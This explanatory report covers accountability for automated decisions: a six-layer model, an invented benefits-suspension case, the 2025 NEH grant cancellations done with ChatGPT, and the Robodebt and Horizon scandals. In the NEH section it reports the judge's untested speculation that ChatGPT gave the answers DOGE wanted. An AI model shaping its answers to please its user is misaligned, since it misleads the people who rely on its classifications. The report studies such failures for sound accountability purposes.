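# Separating model outputs, recommendations, policy determinations and human decisions in accountability design

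## The six layers between a fact and its consequence

Governments and companies use software to help make decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan, interview a job applicant or pay a welfare benefit. Several steps lie between the evidence in such a case and its effect on the person. Somebody records a fact. A statistical model sorts the case into a category. The same model, or an AI agent (a program built around a model that can plan steps and operate other software), proposes an action. An official or a program checks the proposal against a written rule. A person approves it, and a payment stops or an account closes. Accountability design means arranging these steps and their records so that people can later find out what happened at each step and who must answer for it.

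### Accountability as a relation

In everyday political talk, "accountability" is a loose term of praise for honest or responsive institutions. In a 2007 paper on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Bovens proposed a narrower meaning, in which accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

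The consequences can include a ruined reputation as well as legal penalties, and a different body may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can report to a parliament that does. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates accountability from merely handing over information. A company that publishes thorough documentation of its model gives a forum useful material, but it is not yet accountable for a particular case if no one can question it about that case.

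Holding an actor to account also takes some investigation. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, said that accountability includes establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, and applying standards to conduct. Each of these is harder when software has done part of the work. The software cannot be the actor held to account, because it has no obligations and cannot suffer a sanction. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recall that in 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet, which plays a causal part in a shooting but has no intentions.

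### Many hands

A forum needs an actor it can identify, and in organisations that actor is often hard to find. Many people may handle a decision before it takes effect, and those who shaped it may have left by the time it goes wrong. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands, a phrase that goes back to a 1980 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson.

Nissenbaum applied the phrase to computing. As Cooper and colleagues summarise the argument, the most visible cause of a mishap is often separate from the decisions that led to it. The problem arises at four levels. Software companies may have no single person responsible for all development choices; separate teams write separate modules; each program depends on other programs; and hardware can fail in ways that look like faults in the code. Machine learning has involved still more people, since developers now often start from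 a general-purpose model that another company trained without knowing the particular use.

Even the purely causal part of the question can be difficult. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied recommender systems, the software that chooses which films or products to show a user. In one test, nine search routes each nominated up to 200 films, a second step merged the nominations, and a ranking model displayed the top ten. *Mary Poppins* came 15th and so did not appear. Switching off one route, which had never nominated the film, changed nothing. Switching off three other routes instead still left the film out, but switching off all four raised it to sixth place, because the first route had been supporting the film's competitors. Across 258,809 cases from three datasets, tests that switched off one component at a time found at most 7.45 per cent of the causal contributions that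 the fuller test found.

In a welfare office or a bank, by contrast, the steps tend to run in sequence. Removing any one of them would have prevented the outcome, so a search for causes identifies every contributor without distinguishing between them. Nissenbaum, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, holds that people are to blame for a harm when their faulty action caused it. A forum must therefore also know what, if anything, was wrong with each contribution.

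Courts and regulators often skip the search for who was responsible and hold the whole organisation to account. Bovens lists this corporate strategy as one of four ways to deal with the problem of many hands. In a hierarchical strategy, the person at the top takes the blame for everyone. In a collective strategy, any member may have to answer for all the others. An individual strategy holds each person to account for their own contribution. Bovens considers the individual strategy by far the most adequate morally, because hierarchical and collective blame may bear no proportion to what a person did. It also demands the most detailed evidence. Holding the organisation to account can settle who pays compensation, but its managers still have to work out which step to repair.

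An approval can rest on poor grounds even when every contribution to it is competent. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing and an executive who approves the result. The analyst's doubts and assumptions can drop out along the way. A forum would miss this if it inspected each contribution separately, so it has to compare what went into each step with what came out.

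### From four stages to six layers

The idea that automation has separable stages predates current AI. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that machines can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. In a control room, machines might gather and analyse all the readings while the operator makes every choice of action.

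The model was meant to help designers choose what to automate and how far. Some specialists doubt that such models do this well. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of industrial process control, report that the models have been of little use in predicting how well people and machines perform together. That objection concerns performance forecasts and does not undermine the distinction between the functions, which is what matters for accountability.

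For that purpose, however, "selecting an action" is too broad, because it covers a program's suggestion, a check against the rules and an official's choice, and different people answer for these. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, come closer to separating them with a chain of prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, each with its own responsibility. A prediction must be accurate and fair, and a recommendation must rest on proper grounds. A decision requires that the person who adopted the recommendation exercised judgement and could in practice have refused it. An execution requires that the actor had permission and can undo the act.

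Their chain has no separate link for the written rule, and permission comes up only at execution. The six layers in the table below start with the recorded fact and place the rule before the human decision. They also define a human decision as a choice by a person who has the authority, information, competence and time to choose otherwise. Separating the rule from the decider makes it possible to say that an official had permission to do something but chose badly, or chose sensibly but without permission.

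| Layer | Who or what authors it | Content | What would make it wrong | How an affected person could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | A bank, an official, a sensor or the person concerned | A certain event took place, according to a known source | Wrong person, date or amount; a missing entry | Send the record-keeper evidence and ask for a correction |
| Classification | A model, which a vendor or the organisation built and configured | This case is probably of a certain kind | The case is of another kind; errors are more common than the operator believes | Supply facts the model lacked; ask how often it errs in similar cases |
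| Recommendation | A model or agent, working towards an objective that people set | This is the action to take | The grounds do not support the action; a milder one would do | Ask for the grounds and the alternatives; argue for a different action |
| Policy determination | The rule's authors, together with the official or program that applies it | Under this version of the rule, these inputs give this result | Outdated version, false inputs, faulty application or an unlawful rule | Show that the rule's conditions do not hold, or dispute its lawfulness |
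| Human decision | A person with the power to refuse | This is what the organisation will do, for these reasons | No authority, irrelevant reasons or no real judgement | Ask for the reasons; appeal to a superior or a tribunal |
| Consequence | The organisation, and the payment or account systems that carry out its orders | A change in the person's situation | It goes further than the decision, lasts longer or reaches the wrong person | Ask for a halt, a reversal and compensation |

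"Model output" commonly means anything a model produces, including both classifications and recommendations. Unlike a classification, a recommendation includes a choice of action. For example, two officials can agree that a claimant probably has undeclared income but disagree about whether to write to her, visit her or stop her payments.

The layers separate kinds of content and need not match separate pieces of software. A single run of a language model can classify a case and recommend what to do about it in one sentence, and a caseworker with no computer can do the same. Some processes lack a layer, as when a program stops a payment without any person deciding to. The law may also merge layers. Darapaneni and colleagues cite the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as the decision itself where the lender's refusal depended on it.

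The last column of the table assumes that people can see the layer they want to challenge. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), who worked on a municipality's assessment of an AI recruitment tool, argue that a system is transparent to someone only as far as it can answer that person's legitimate questions. A rejected candidate who asks why is asking about a process that includes the criteria, the competition and the people who decided, so explaining the algorithm alone cannot answer the question. They add that a right to correct errors is of little use to people who cannot see them. The obstacle is partly organisational, since information about the model may sit with the vendor, and information about everything that followed with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

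### An invented benefits case

Suppose a benefits agency's records show a deposit of 2,400 into a claimant's account. The deposit is a friend's repayment of a loan, but a model scores it 0.81 for undeclared income, on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI agent reads the score and recommends that the agency suspend her benefit. The agency's written rule permits suspension above 2,000 with an officer's approval. An officer approves the recommendation after 40 seconds, and the payment stops.

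Real agencies are acquiring the means to run such a process. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already checks claimants' earnings against tax records, but DWP (2025) explained in a factsheet that it relied on claimants to report their savings and time spent abroad. An Act of December 2025 lets the department send banks "eligibility verification notices" to check whether people meet the conditions for certain benefits, as the law firm Hogan Lovells describes in *Banks and EMIs face detailed new information and account direct deduction obligations*. The *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations* (2025) brought that power into force two months after the Act passed.

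An agency might sum up the invented case by telling the claimant that "the system suspended her". That sentence combines six questions that have different answers.

Did 2,400 arrive in her account? It did, and the bank's entry is accurate.

The money was not undeclared income, so the classification is wrong. The model may still be working as its makers intended. If scores near 0.81 are right about 81 times in 100, then about 19 in 100 such cases are false alarms, and hers is one of them. A forum would have to ask the agency whether it had checked that accuracy rate and what it planned to do about the false alarms.

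Even someone who trusts the score has reason to doubt that the agent should have proposed suspension. A letter asking where the money came from would have cost little and would have uncovered the loan. The doubt concerns the agent's objective and the options its designers gave it, so improving the model's accuracy would not resolve it.

The rule allowed suspension because 2,400 is above 2,000 and an officer approved. It did not require suspension, so the officer could have refused. If the threshold is too low, or if the rule should require an inquiry first, the people who wrote the rule are accountable for that.

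The facts so far do not establish whether the officer made a decision. Forty seconds might be enough for an experienced officer with a clear file. It might also point to rubber-stamping, meaning approval without judgement. This is possibly due to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and search less for evidence against it. A forum would need to know what was on the officer's screen, whether the officer could have telephoned the claimant, and what happens to officers who refuse. A decision record made at the time and stating the grounds would supply part of this information.

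The claimant lost her income, and that loss was real whether or not anyone had made a mistake. In *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025), a briefing for members of parliament, the British charity Child Poverty Action Group warned that suspending benefits during an investigation risks causing hardship and destitution. The agency can pay the arrears later, but that will not undo an eviction or a month of missed meals.

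The agency could have said instead that "the officer suspended her", which blames the nearest human and hides just as much. Montgomery (2026), in the opinion article *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, treats the two sentences as the same evasion. Workday and Air Canada have each attributed the decision to someone or something else. Workday, a software company facing a lawsuit over its hiring tools, says that employers make the decisions, and Air Canada once told a tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

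The claimant has to work out where to send her complaint. If she says the agency's data are wrong, a clerk can check that the agency's copy matches the bank's entry and close the complaint. If she says the officer broke the rules, a supervisor can look up the threshold and close it too. She has to reach someone with the power to reopen the classification, and to do that she must first learn that a model classified her friend's repayment as income.

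## How 1,400 humanities grants were cancelled with ChatGPT's help

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the United States agency that funds research, archives, museums and teaching in subjects such as history and philosophy. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 NEH grant holders received notice that their funding had ended. The cancelled grants were worth over $100 million. President Trump had created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) that January to cut federal spending. Two of its staff members had drawn up the lists of grants to cancel using spreadsheets, keyword searches and ChatGPT.

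Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual scholars and writers sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On 7 May 2026, a federal court in New York ruled for them without a trial. Judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* quotes enough emails, spreadsheet cells and depositions for a reader to follow the grants through each of the six layers.

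### From a project description to "Yes"

The recorded facts were short project descriptions in a spreadsheet that NEH staff compiled in early 2025, after Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". The NEH staff rated each grant from the previous four years as high, medium, low or not applicable. In mid-March they gave the spreadsheet to the two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh. Neither man had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration.

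Cavanaugh testified that they looked at the description, the size of the grant and whether any money remained unpaid. They did not open the applications, the projects' websites or the assessments that NEH's reviewers had written. Nothing in the opinion suggests that the descriptions were false, but they were summaries, and the two men treated them as complete.

Fox had begun sorting grants before he first met NEH's leaders. He searched the descriptions for terms on a list he called "Detection Codes", which included "tribal", "immigrants", "melting pot", "equality" and "gay". He filed the results under "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective.

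Fox used ChatGPT for the grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He submitted each description with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

ChatGPT returned "Yes" for DEI on a study of how the plastics industry had persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes, with an explanation that restated the topic and ended with "#DEI". It also returned "Yes" for the restoration of the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, with the explanation that the work would celebrate Dutch colonial culture. It classified a discussion series on the experiences of Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read war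 literature. The reason given for excluding the programme was that it "focuses on veterans".

The question probably caused many of these errors. The words "at all" set the threshold close to zero, and a yes-or-no answer can't express doubt or degree. McMahon observed that a general reference to history, culture or identity was often enough for a "Yes". She also speculated that ChatGPT had guessed the answer DOGE wanted and gave it. She cited no test of that idea, and the wording of the question explains much of the pattern without it, though it hardly explains the plastics study.

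### The merged lists

ChatGPT answered a question about a grant's subject matter and was not asked what should happen to the grant. The aim of cancelling grants came from Fox, who testified that he was looking for additional grants "to terminate". Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, and under that working rule, classifying a grant as related to DEI became a recommendation to cancel it.

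Fox then combined ChatGPT's answers with the ratings from NEH's staff. The resulting spreadsheets gave each grant a "Yes" or "No" for DEI and a short "DEI Rationale", which he had copied word for word from ChatGPT. He sent the lists to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman.

Nobody told McDonald where the rationales came from. He testified that he had not known about ChatGPT and did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. When the plaintiffs' lawyers showed him some of the rationales, he disowned several. Two of these were for a plan to digitise African-American newspapers from California and a pilot project for displaying old medical books with movable flaps, both of which ChatGPT had linked to inclusivity. If the list had shown which entries came from his staff and which came from a chatbot working with an undefined term, he would have had a reason to check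 the chatbot's entries before the notices went out.

### Two sets of rules

Under the 1965 Act that created NEH, the chairperson awards grants with the advice of the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the chairperson and 26 private citizens. Applications normally go through a peer-review panel, the staff and the council before the chairperson acts on them. Congress included the culture of "a minority, inner city, rural, or tribal community" among the subjects NEH may support, and told the chairperson to give particular regard to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. For grants already awarded, the Act imposes reporting duties and sets consequences for recipients who fail to carry out the funded purpose. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades at NEH, could remember only "a couple" of cancellations, and the examples he recalled involved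 grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

Trump's executive orders conflicted with the Act over which subjects deserved support, but they did not change who had the power to decide. Trump directed agency heads to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed, and assigned DOGE's teams to advise them. So even under the orders, Fox and Cavanaugh could recommend cancellations, but McDonald would have to decide whether to make them.

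The two men also went beyond the orders' subject matter. Wolfson testified that they made clear they were targeting any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it concerned DEI. Government lawyers pointed to a regulation that lets a federal agency end an award that no longer serves the agency's priorities. McMahon replied that this power belongs to the agency and exists only "to the extent authorized by law".

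### "It's your decision"

On 31 March 2025 Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer that McDonald "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

McDonald answered the next day. He wrote that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the stated rationale showed it had no DEI component, and that DOGE should let such projects continue. But he conceded, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the notices, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom with his permission, and sent them from email accounts outside NEH.

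Fox and Cavanaugh made choices when they overruled McDonald and added grants of their own. It is less clear whether they exercised judgement on ChatGPT's answers. Fox described those answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name one grant for which he had read the rationale, disagreed with it and spared the project.

DOGE's lists of grants to cancel contained about 1,477 entries. Only about 40 grants from Joe Biden's presidency survived, including those for editions of the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. On the night of 3 April, Fox reported that 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organisations had gone out, with the cancellations backdated to the previous day. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 were marked as DEI. Several hundred others had no such mark and lost their funding because they dated from Biden's presidency, so ChatGPT's answers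 cannot explain all the cancellations.

Some recipients had planned their work around the grants. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the antiquities trade. According to her complaint, NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job to write the book. DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before it was due to start.

A recipient could not have told from the notice how the decision had been made. In one version, DOGE's staff wrote that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms and that NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. They did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, and gave McDonald's email address for urgent questions.

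### What the court held

The first holding concerns the power to cancel the grants. Government lawyers maintained that McDonald had made the decisions, and he testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon found that documents from the time contradicted this so thoroughly that no question remained for trial, and she called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf". McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not, and NEH's chief information officer had told a grantee that DOGE cancelled the award without the staff realising it.

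After finding that DOGE had made the decisions, she concluded that it lacked the authority to make them. In separate litigation over public access to DOGE's records, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE was a purely advisory body that Congress had not created. Officials who could only advise had no power to end a grant over the chairman's objection. The cancellations were therefore *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the officials' legal powers.

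The second holding rests on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A government may choose its own messages, and Congress may limit what a programme pays for, but NEH's grants support what private scholars and writers want to say. McMahon held that officials may not withdraw such support because they dislike the viewpoint they see in a project or associate the project with a political opponent. The point about political association applied to the grants that had not been marked as DEI.

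Third, she held that officials had denied the recipients equal protection of the law. Fox's search terms and many of ChatGPT's rationales singled out projects because they concerned a particular race, religion or sex. American courts allow government to classify by race or religion only for a compelling purpose and by narrowly drawn means. The government gave merit and waste reduction as its purposes, but Fox and Cavanaugh had never assessed the projects' merit.

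Many of the DEI labels were wrong, but McMahon held that this made no legal difference, because cancelling grants for their supposed viewpoint was unconstitutional whether or not the labels were correct. A more accurate model would not have flagged the Albany house, but it would still have flagged the histories of slavery and the Holocaust, and cancelling those grants was equally unlawful.

The judge declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the notices and inform every affected recipient. She did not order it to pay. Claims for money due under a federal contract generally belong in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims. NEH may still end a particular grant on lawful grounds.

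### The argument that ChatGPT did the classifying

McMahon understood the government to argue that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. The government's lawyers made a milder claim in the words she quoted from their brief, writing that Fox had used ChatGPT to bring out context and to "inform DEI rationale". She rejected both versions because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers, which made ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument".

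The government had in effect given two accounts of the same cancellations. It attributed the decision to McDonald when the issue was authority, and the classification of the grants to ChatGPT when the issue was discrimination. Both accounts drew attention away from Fox and Cavanaugh, who had written the prompt and overruled the chairman.

The holding on AI is narrow. When officials adopt a model's classifications as part of an official action, those classifications count as the government's own for constitutional purposes. The result did not strictly depend on this holding, because Fox testified that he agreed with several of the classifications, and he had compiled his "Detection Codes" himself. The ruling that DOGE lacked authority would stand even if nobody had used AI.

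Other passages about AI are remarks, not rulings. They include the speculation about ChatGPT's eagerness to please and a comparison with lawyers who file briefs containing invented citations. McMahon did not hold that officials must define the terms in a prompt, disclose their use of a chatbot or have a person check each answer. The claims under the Administrative Procedure Act would have brought her closer to such questions, because courts applying that Act ask whether an agency examined the relevant evidence and gave a reasoned explanation. She left those claims undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on her power to hear them and ruling on them would have added nothing to the remedy.

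Press coverage has made the case sound broader than it is. IBTimes UK, in *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*, discussed it under the heading "A Precedent for AI in Government Decisions", but a trial court's opinion can only persuade other judges, not bind them. The article also said ChatGPT scanned for keywords, which conflates Fox's word search with his later prompt. Bloomberg Law's headline *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) reflects the judge's tone better than the legal grounds for her ruling.

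WTOP News reported in *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) that it was not clear on the evening of the ruling whether the government would appeal. Appeals from that court go to the Second Circuit, which can narrow or reverse any of the three holdings. The plaintiffs had already appealed there in August 2025 to challenge the dismissal of some of their claims, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. Courts elsewhere are also considering the power to cancel awarded grants. In December 2026, Ferrarin reported in *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations* that an appeals panel had refused to suspend a judgment against ending such grants solely on the basis of the president's current priorities.

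### How the court could tell who decided

McMahon had reached a different conclusion about DOGE's authority in 2025, when she temporarily halted the cancellations. She found then that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on that point. They had not yet been able to demand documents or question witnesses, and she knew almost nothing about the part DOGE and ChatGPT had played.

The government then produced 27 documents as the official record of the decision. All came from NEH, and none showed who had selected the grants or by what criteria. Because a court has to judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency had at the time, McMahon ordered a fuller search in December 2025. About 3,700 more documents followed, including the first evidence of the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT.

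With these and the depositions, she could compare versions of the lists, match the rationales to ChatGPT's answers and check McDonald's testimony against his own email. People with no authority over the grants had decided their fate in place of the official who had it, and the 27 documents would have concealed this.

Some evidence was permanently lost. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. McMahon criticised the government's record-keeping but imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without the missing messages and had not shown that anyone destroyed them to deprive the plaintiffs of evidence.

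The typed signature still misleads people about who cancelled the grants. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* attributes the cancellations to McDonald, "relying on information supplied by subordinates".

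## Recorded facts and model classifications

The spreadsheets that reached NEH's acting chairman put project descriptions written by staff next to labels written by ChatGPT, and the format did not distinguish between them. Most databases allow the same confusion. A bank's entry, a claimant's statement and a model's prediction can each fill a cell, and an official who opens the file months later sees all three as the same kind of data.

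### From an event to a label

A fact enters a system when a person or device records an event in a format that software can store. The format's designer has already decided what can be recorded. In the hypothetical benefits case, the bank's entry had fields for an amount and a date but none for the reason a friend sent the money. The agency must then match the entry to the right person and copy it without error.

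A model turns such entries into a score. Developers usually train it on past cases with known outcomes, and it gives higher scores to new cases that resemble past frauds. Those outcomes come from earlier investigations, so they omit any kind of fraud that investigators never looked for. The score works as a probability only if someone has checked it against real outcomes.

Someone sets a threshold to turn scores into labels, and cases at or above it are labeled "flagged." A vendor may ship a default value, or a manager may pick the value that yields as many flags as the investigators can handle. Either way, the threshold determines how many honest people the agency will flag for each fraud it catches.

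The threshold for flagging a claim depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let *H* be the harm of flagging an honest claimant, *M* the harm of missing a fraudulent one, and *p* the probability that a given claim is fraudulent. Flagging the claim has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*, and leaving it alone has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, so flagging does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *M*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. It should be 0.8 if flagging an honest person is four times as bad as missing a fraud, and 0.2 if missing a fraud is four times as bad.

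The agency cannot derive *H* and *M* from claims data, because they express how much it cares about each kind of error. *H* also depends on what happens after the flag. Suspending a benefit does much more harm than sending a letter asking about a deposit, so a threshold that suits letters may be far too low for suspensions. A vendor seldom knows which action the deployer plans to take, which is a reason for the deployer to set the threshold and record a named official's reasons for it.

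### What a flag is worth

Suppose the agency runs its model on 10,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are fraudulent. The model flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not fraudulent | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flags, 180 are right, or about 27 per cent. The figure is this low because there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so the small share of honest claims that the model flags outnumbers the frauds it catches. Many people expect a model that catches 90 per cent of frauds to be right about 90 per cent of the people it flags.

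The share of correct flags therefore depends on both the model and how common fraud is. If 20 per cent of claims were fraudulent, the same model would produce 1,800 correct flags and 400 false ones, so 82 per cent of its flags would be right. An agency can't take this share from a vendor's trial on a different population. Overall accuracy is even less useful. When 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, this model labels 94.9 per cent of claims correctly, while a program that never flagged anyone would label 98 per cent correctly.

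Raising the threshold would make a larger share of the flags correct, but more frauds would be missed. If a stricter setting catches 60 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest claims, it produces 120 correct flags and 98 false ones, so 55 per cent are correct. Compared with the first setting, it wrongly flags 392 fewer honest people and misses 60 more frauds. The looser setting therefore produces between six and seven more false accusations for each extra fraud caught, which might be tolerable if the accusation is a polite letter.

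Suppose the file entry is "fraud" instead of "flagged; 27 per cent of such flags are correct". An officer can see from the longer entry that the claimant is probably honest and that the next step is to find out more, but has no reason to look further after reading "fraud". The single word also hides differences between flags. A claimant with a well-tested score of 0.81 is a much stronger suspect than one who barely reached the threshold, and the many weak flags lower the average to 27 per cent.

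The damage grows when the file is shared or reused. A housing office that receives a copy may treat the entry as a second, independent piece of evidence. If the agency later trains a new model on its files, the training data will include the 490 honest claimants as examples of fraud. Fraud also involves dishonesty, and a pattern of bank deposits rarely shows what anyone knew or intended.

People misread other status words in similar ways. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) gives the example of people who read "accepted" as "true" and "released" as "cleared for any use". He proposes that each decision record state what the status does not establish. In one of his constructed cases, two of three annotators want to label a dataset item as a medical device, while a model gives the same answer as the third. The record lists the model's answer as evidence, names the reviewer and the policy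 that settled the matter, and adds that the label does not make the product a regulated medical device. The benefits agency could likewise write that a flag does not establish undeclared income or intent.

### Robodebt

An inference can be mistaken for a fact even when no machine learning is involved. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money between 2015 and 2019, based on simple division.

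The law made a person's benefit depend on what they actually earned in each fortnight. The department had recipients' own fortnightly declarations. It also obtained from the tax office the totals that employers had reported, which covered longer periods, sometimes a whole financial year. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the program divided each total evenly across the fortnights of the period. If the resulting figure exceeded what a recipient could earn on full benefit, the department assumed it had overpaid them.

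For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all, and then receive a benefit while studying from January to June. Averaging her earnings over the Australian financial year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. If she truthfully declares no earnings for the last 13, she will appear to have concealed A$13,000. The employer's total and her declarations are correct, but the fortnightly figures the program calculated are false.

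Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, had also worked for half of a year and studied for the rest. Uneven earnings like hers were normal. The policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results in an article republished by Austaxpolicy. Among recipients who had earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, and the share was no higher than 10 per cent for any payment type. More than 80 per cent of those whose income varied had periods when it was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

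For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax data with recipients' declarations and investigated mismatches. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, where necessary, asked employers for exact payments. Robodebt's designers proposed to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. The tax figure became the primary source, and recipients had to disprove it for periods up to five years back, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

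The process made the inference look confirmed when it was not. If a recipient did not reply, the program averaged the income and raised a debt. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and some letters went to addresses that former recipients had left. Other people logged on and agreed that the annual total was correct, as it often was, but no one warned them that the program would then average it.

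At each further step the department claimed more than its evidence supported. It treated a mismatch as an overpayment and the overpayment as a debt. It then added a 10 per cent penalty, which presupposed that the recipient had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. Ministers often spoke of mistaken declarations and fraud together, although the evidence before the Royal Commission was that welfare fraud was minuscule.

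Some officials knew that the method was doubtful. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who in 2017 found the scheme consistent with the legislation. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It referred no one to prosecutors, because it had too little admissible evidence.

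The sums are now fairly well established. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement, put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, asserted against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. Under the June 2026 settlement, it will pay up to A$548.5 million, in addition to A$112 million from an earlier settlement. The new sum includes A$475 million in compensation, of which A$35 million goes to the company that funded part of the litigation.

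SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement and that the robodebt scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The scheme's designers had expected it to produce most of a A$1.7 billion saving. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and individually assessed payments from mid-2028.

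### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Robodebt, the stored data were mostly sound but the calculation was wrong. The Horizon accounting software at Britain's Post Office also created records of events that had not happened. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, and branches began using it in 1999. The subpostmasters who ran the branches counted the cash in the till, and Horizon calculated how much should be there. If the till held less, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases involving Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

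In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to transfer £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen froze, and because the subpostmaster pressed Enter repeatedly, Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts then showed a shortfall of £24,000 in cash that had never existed. In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without subpostmasters knowing.

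The law of evidence made such errors hard to expose. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Commission thought this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then presumed, under the common law, that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster therefore had to produce some evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems.

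Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in May 2024 but left the presumption unchanged. From January to April 2025 the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on changing it. The main difficulty is scope, because text messages and photographs appear in many prosecutions, and a duty to prove every device reliable would burden cases in which nobody doubts that evidence. A narrower duty to disclose a system's known faults and error logs before relying on its records would have helped the subpostmasters.

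### Labelling where data came from

Both failures would have been easier to spot if each entry had been labelled with its origin. Three labels cover most cases. An entry is *observed* if a person or instrument registered the event itself, *reported* if someone stated that it happened, and *inferred* if a person or program worked it out from other data, as with every model score. In Robodebt, the employer's annual total was reported and the fortnightly figure was inferred.

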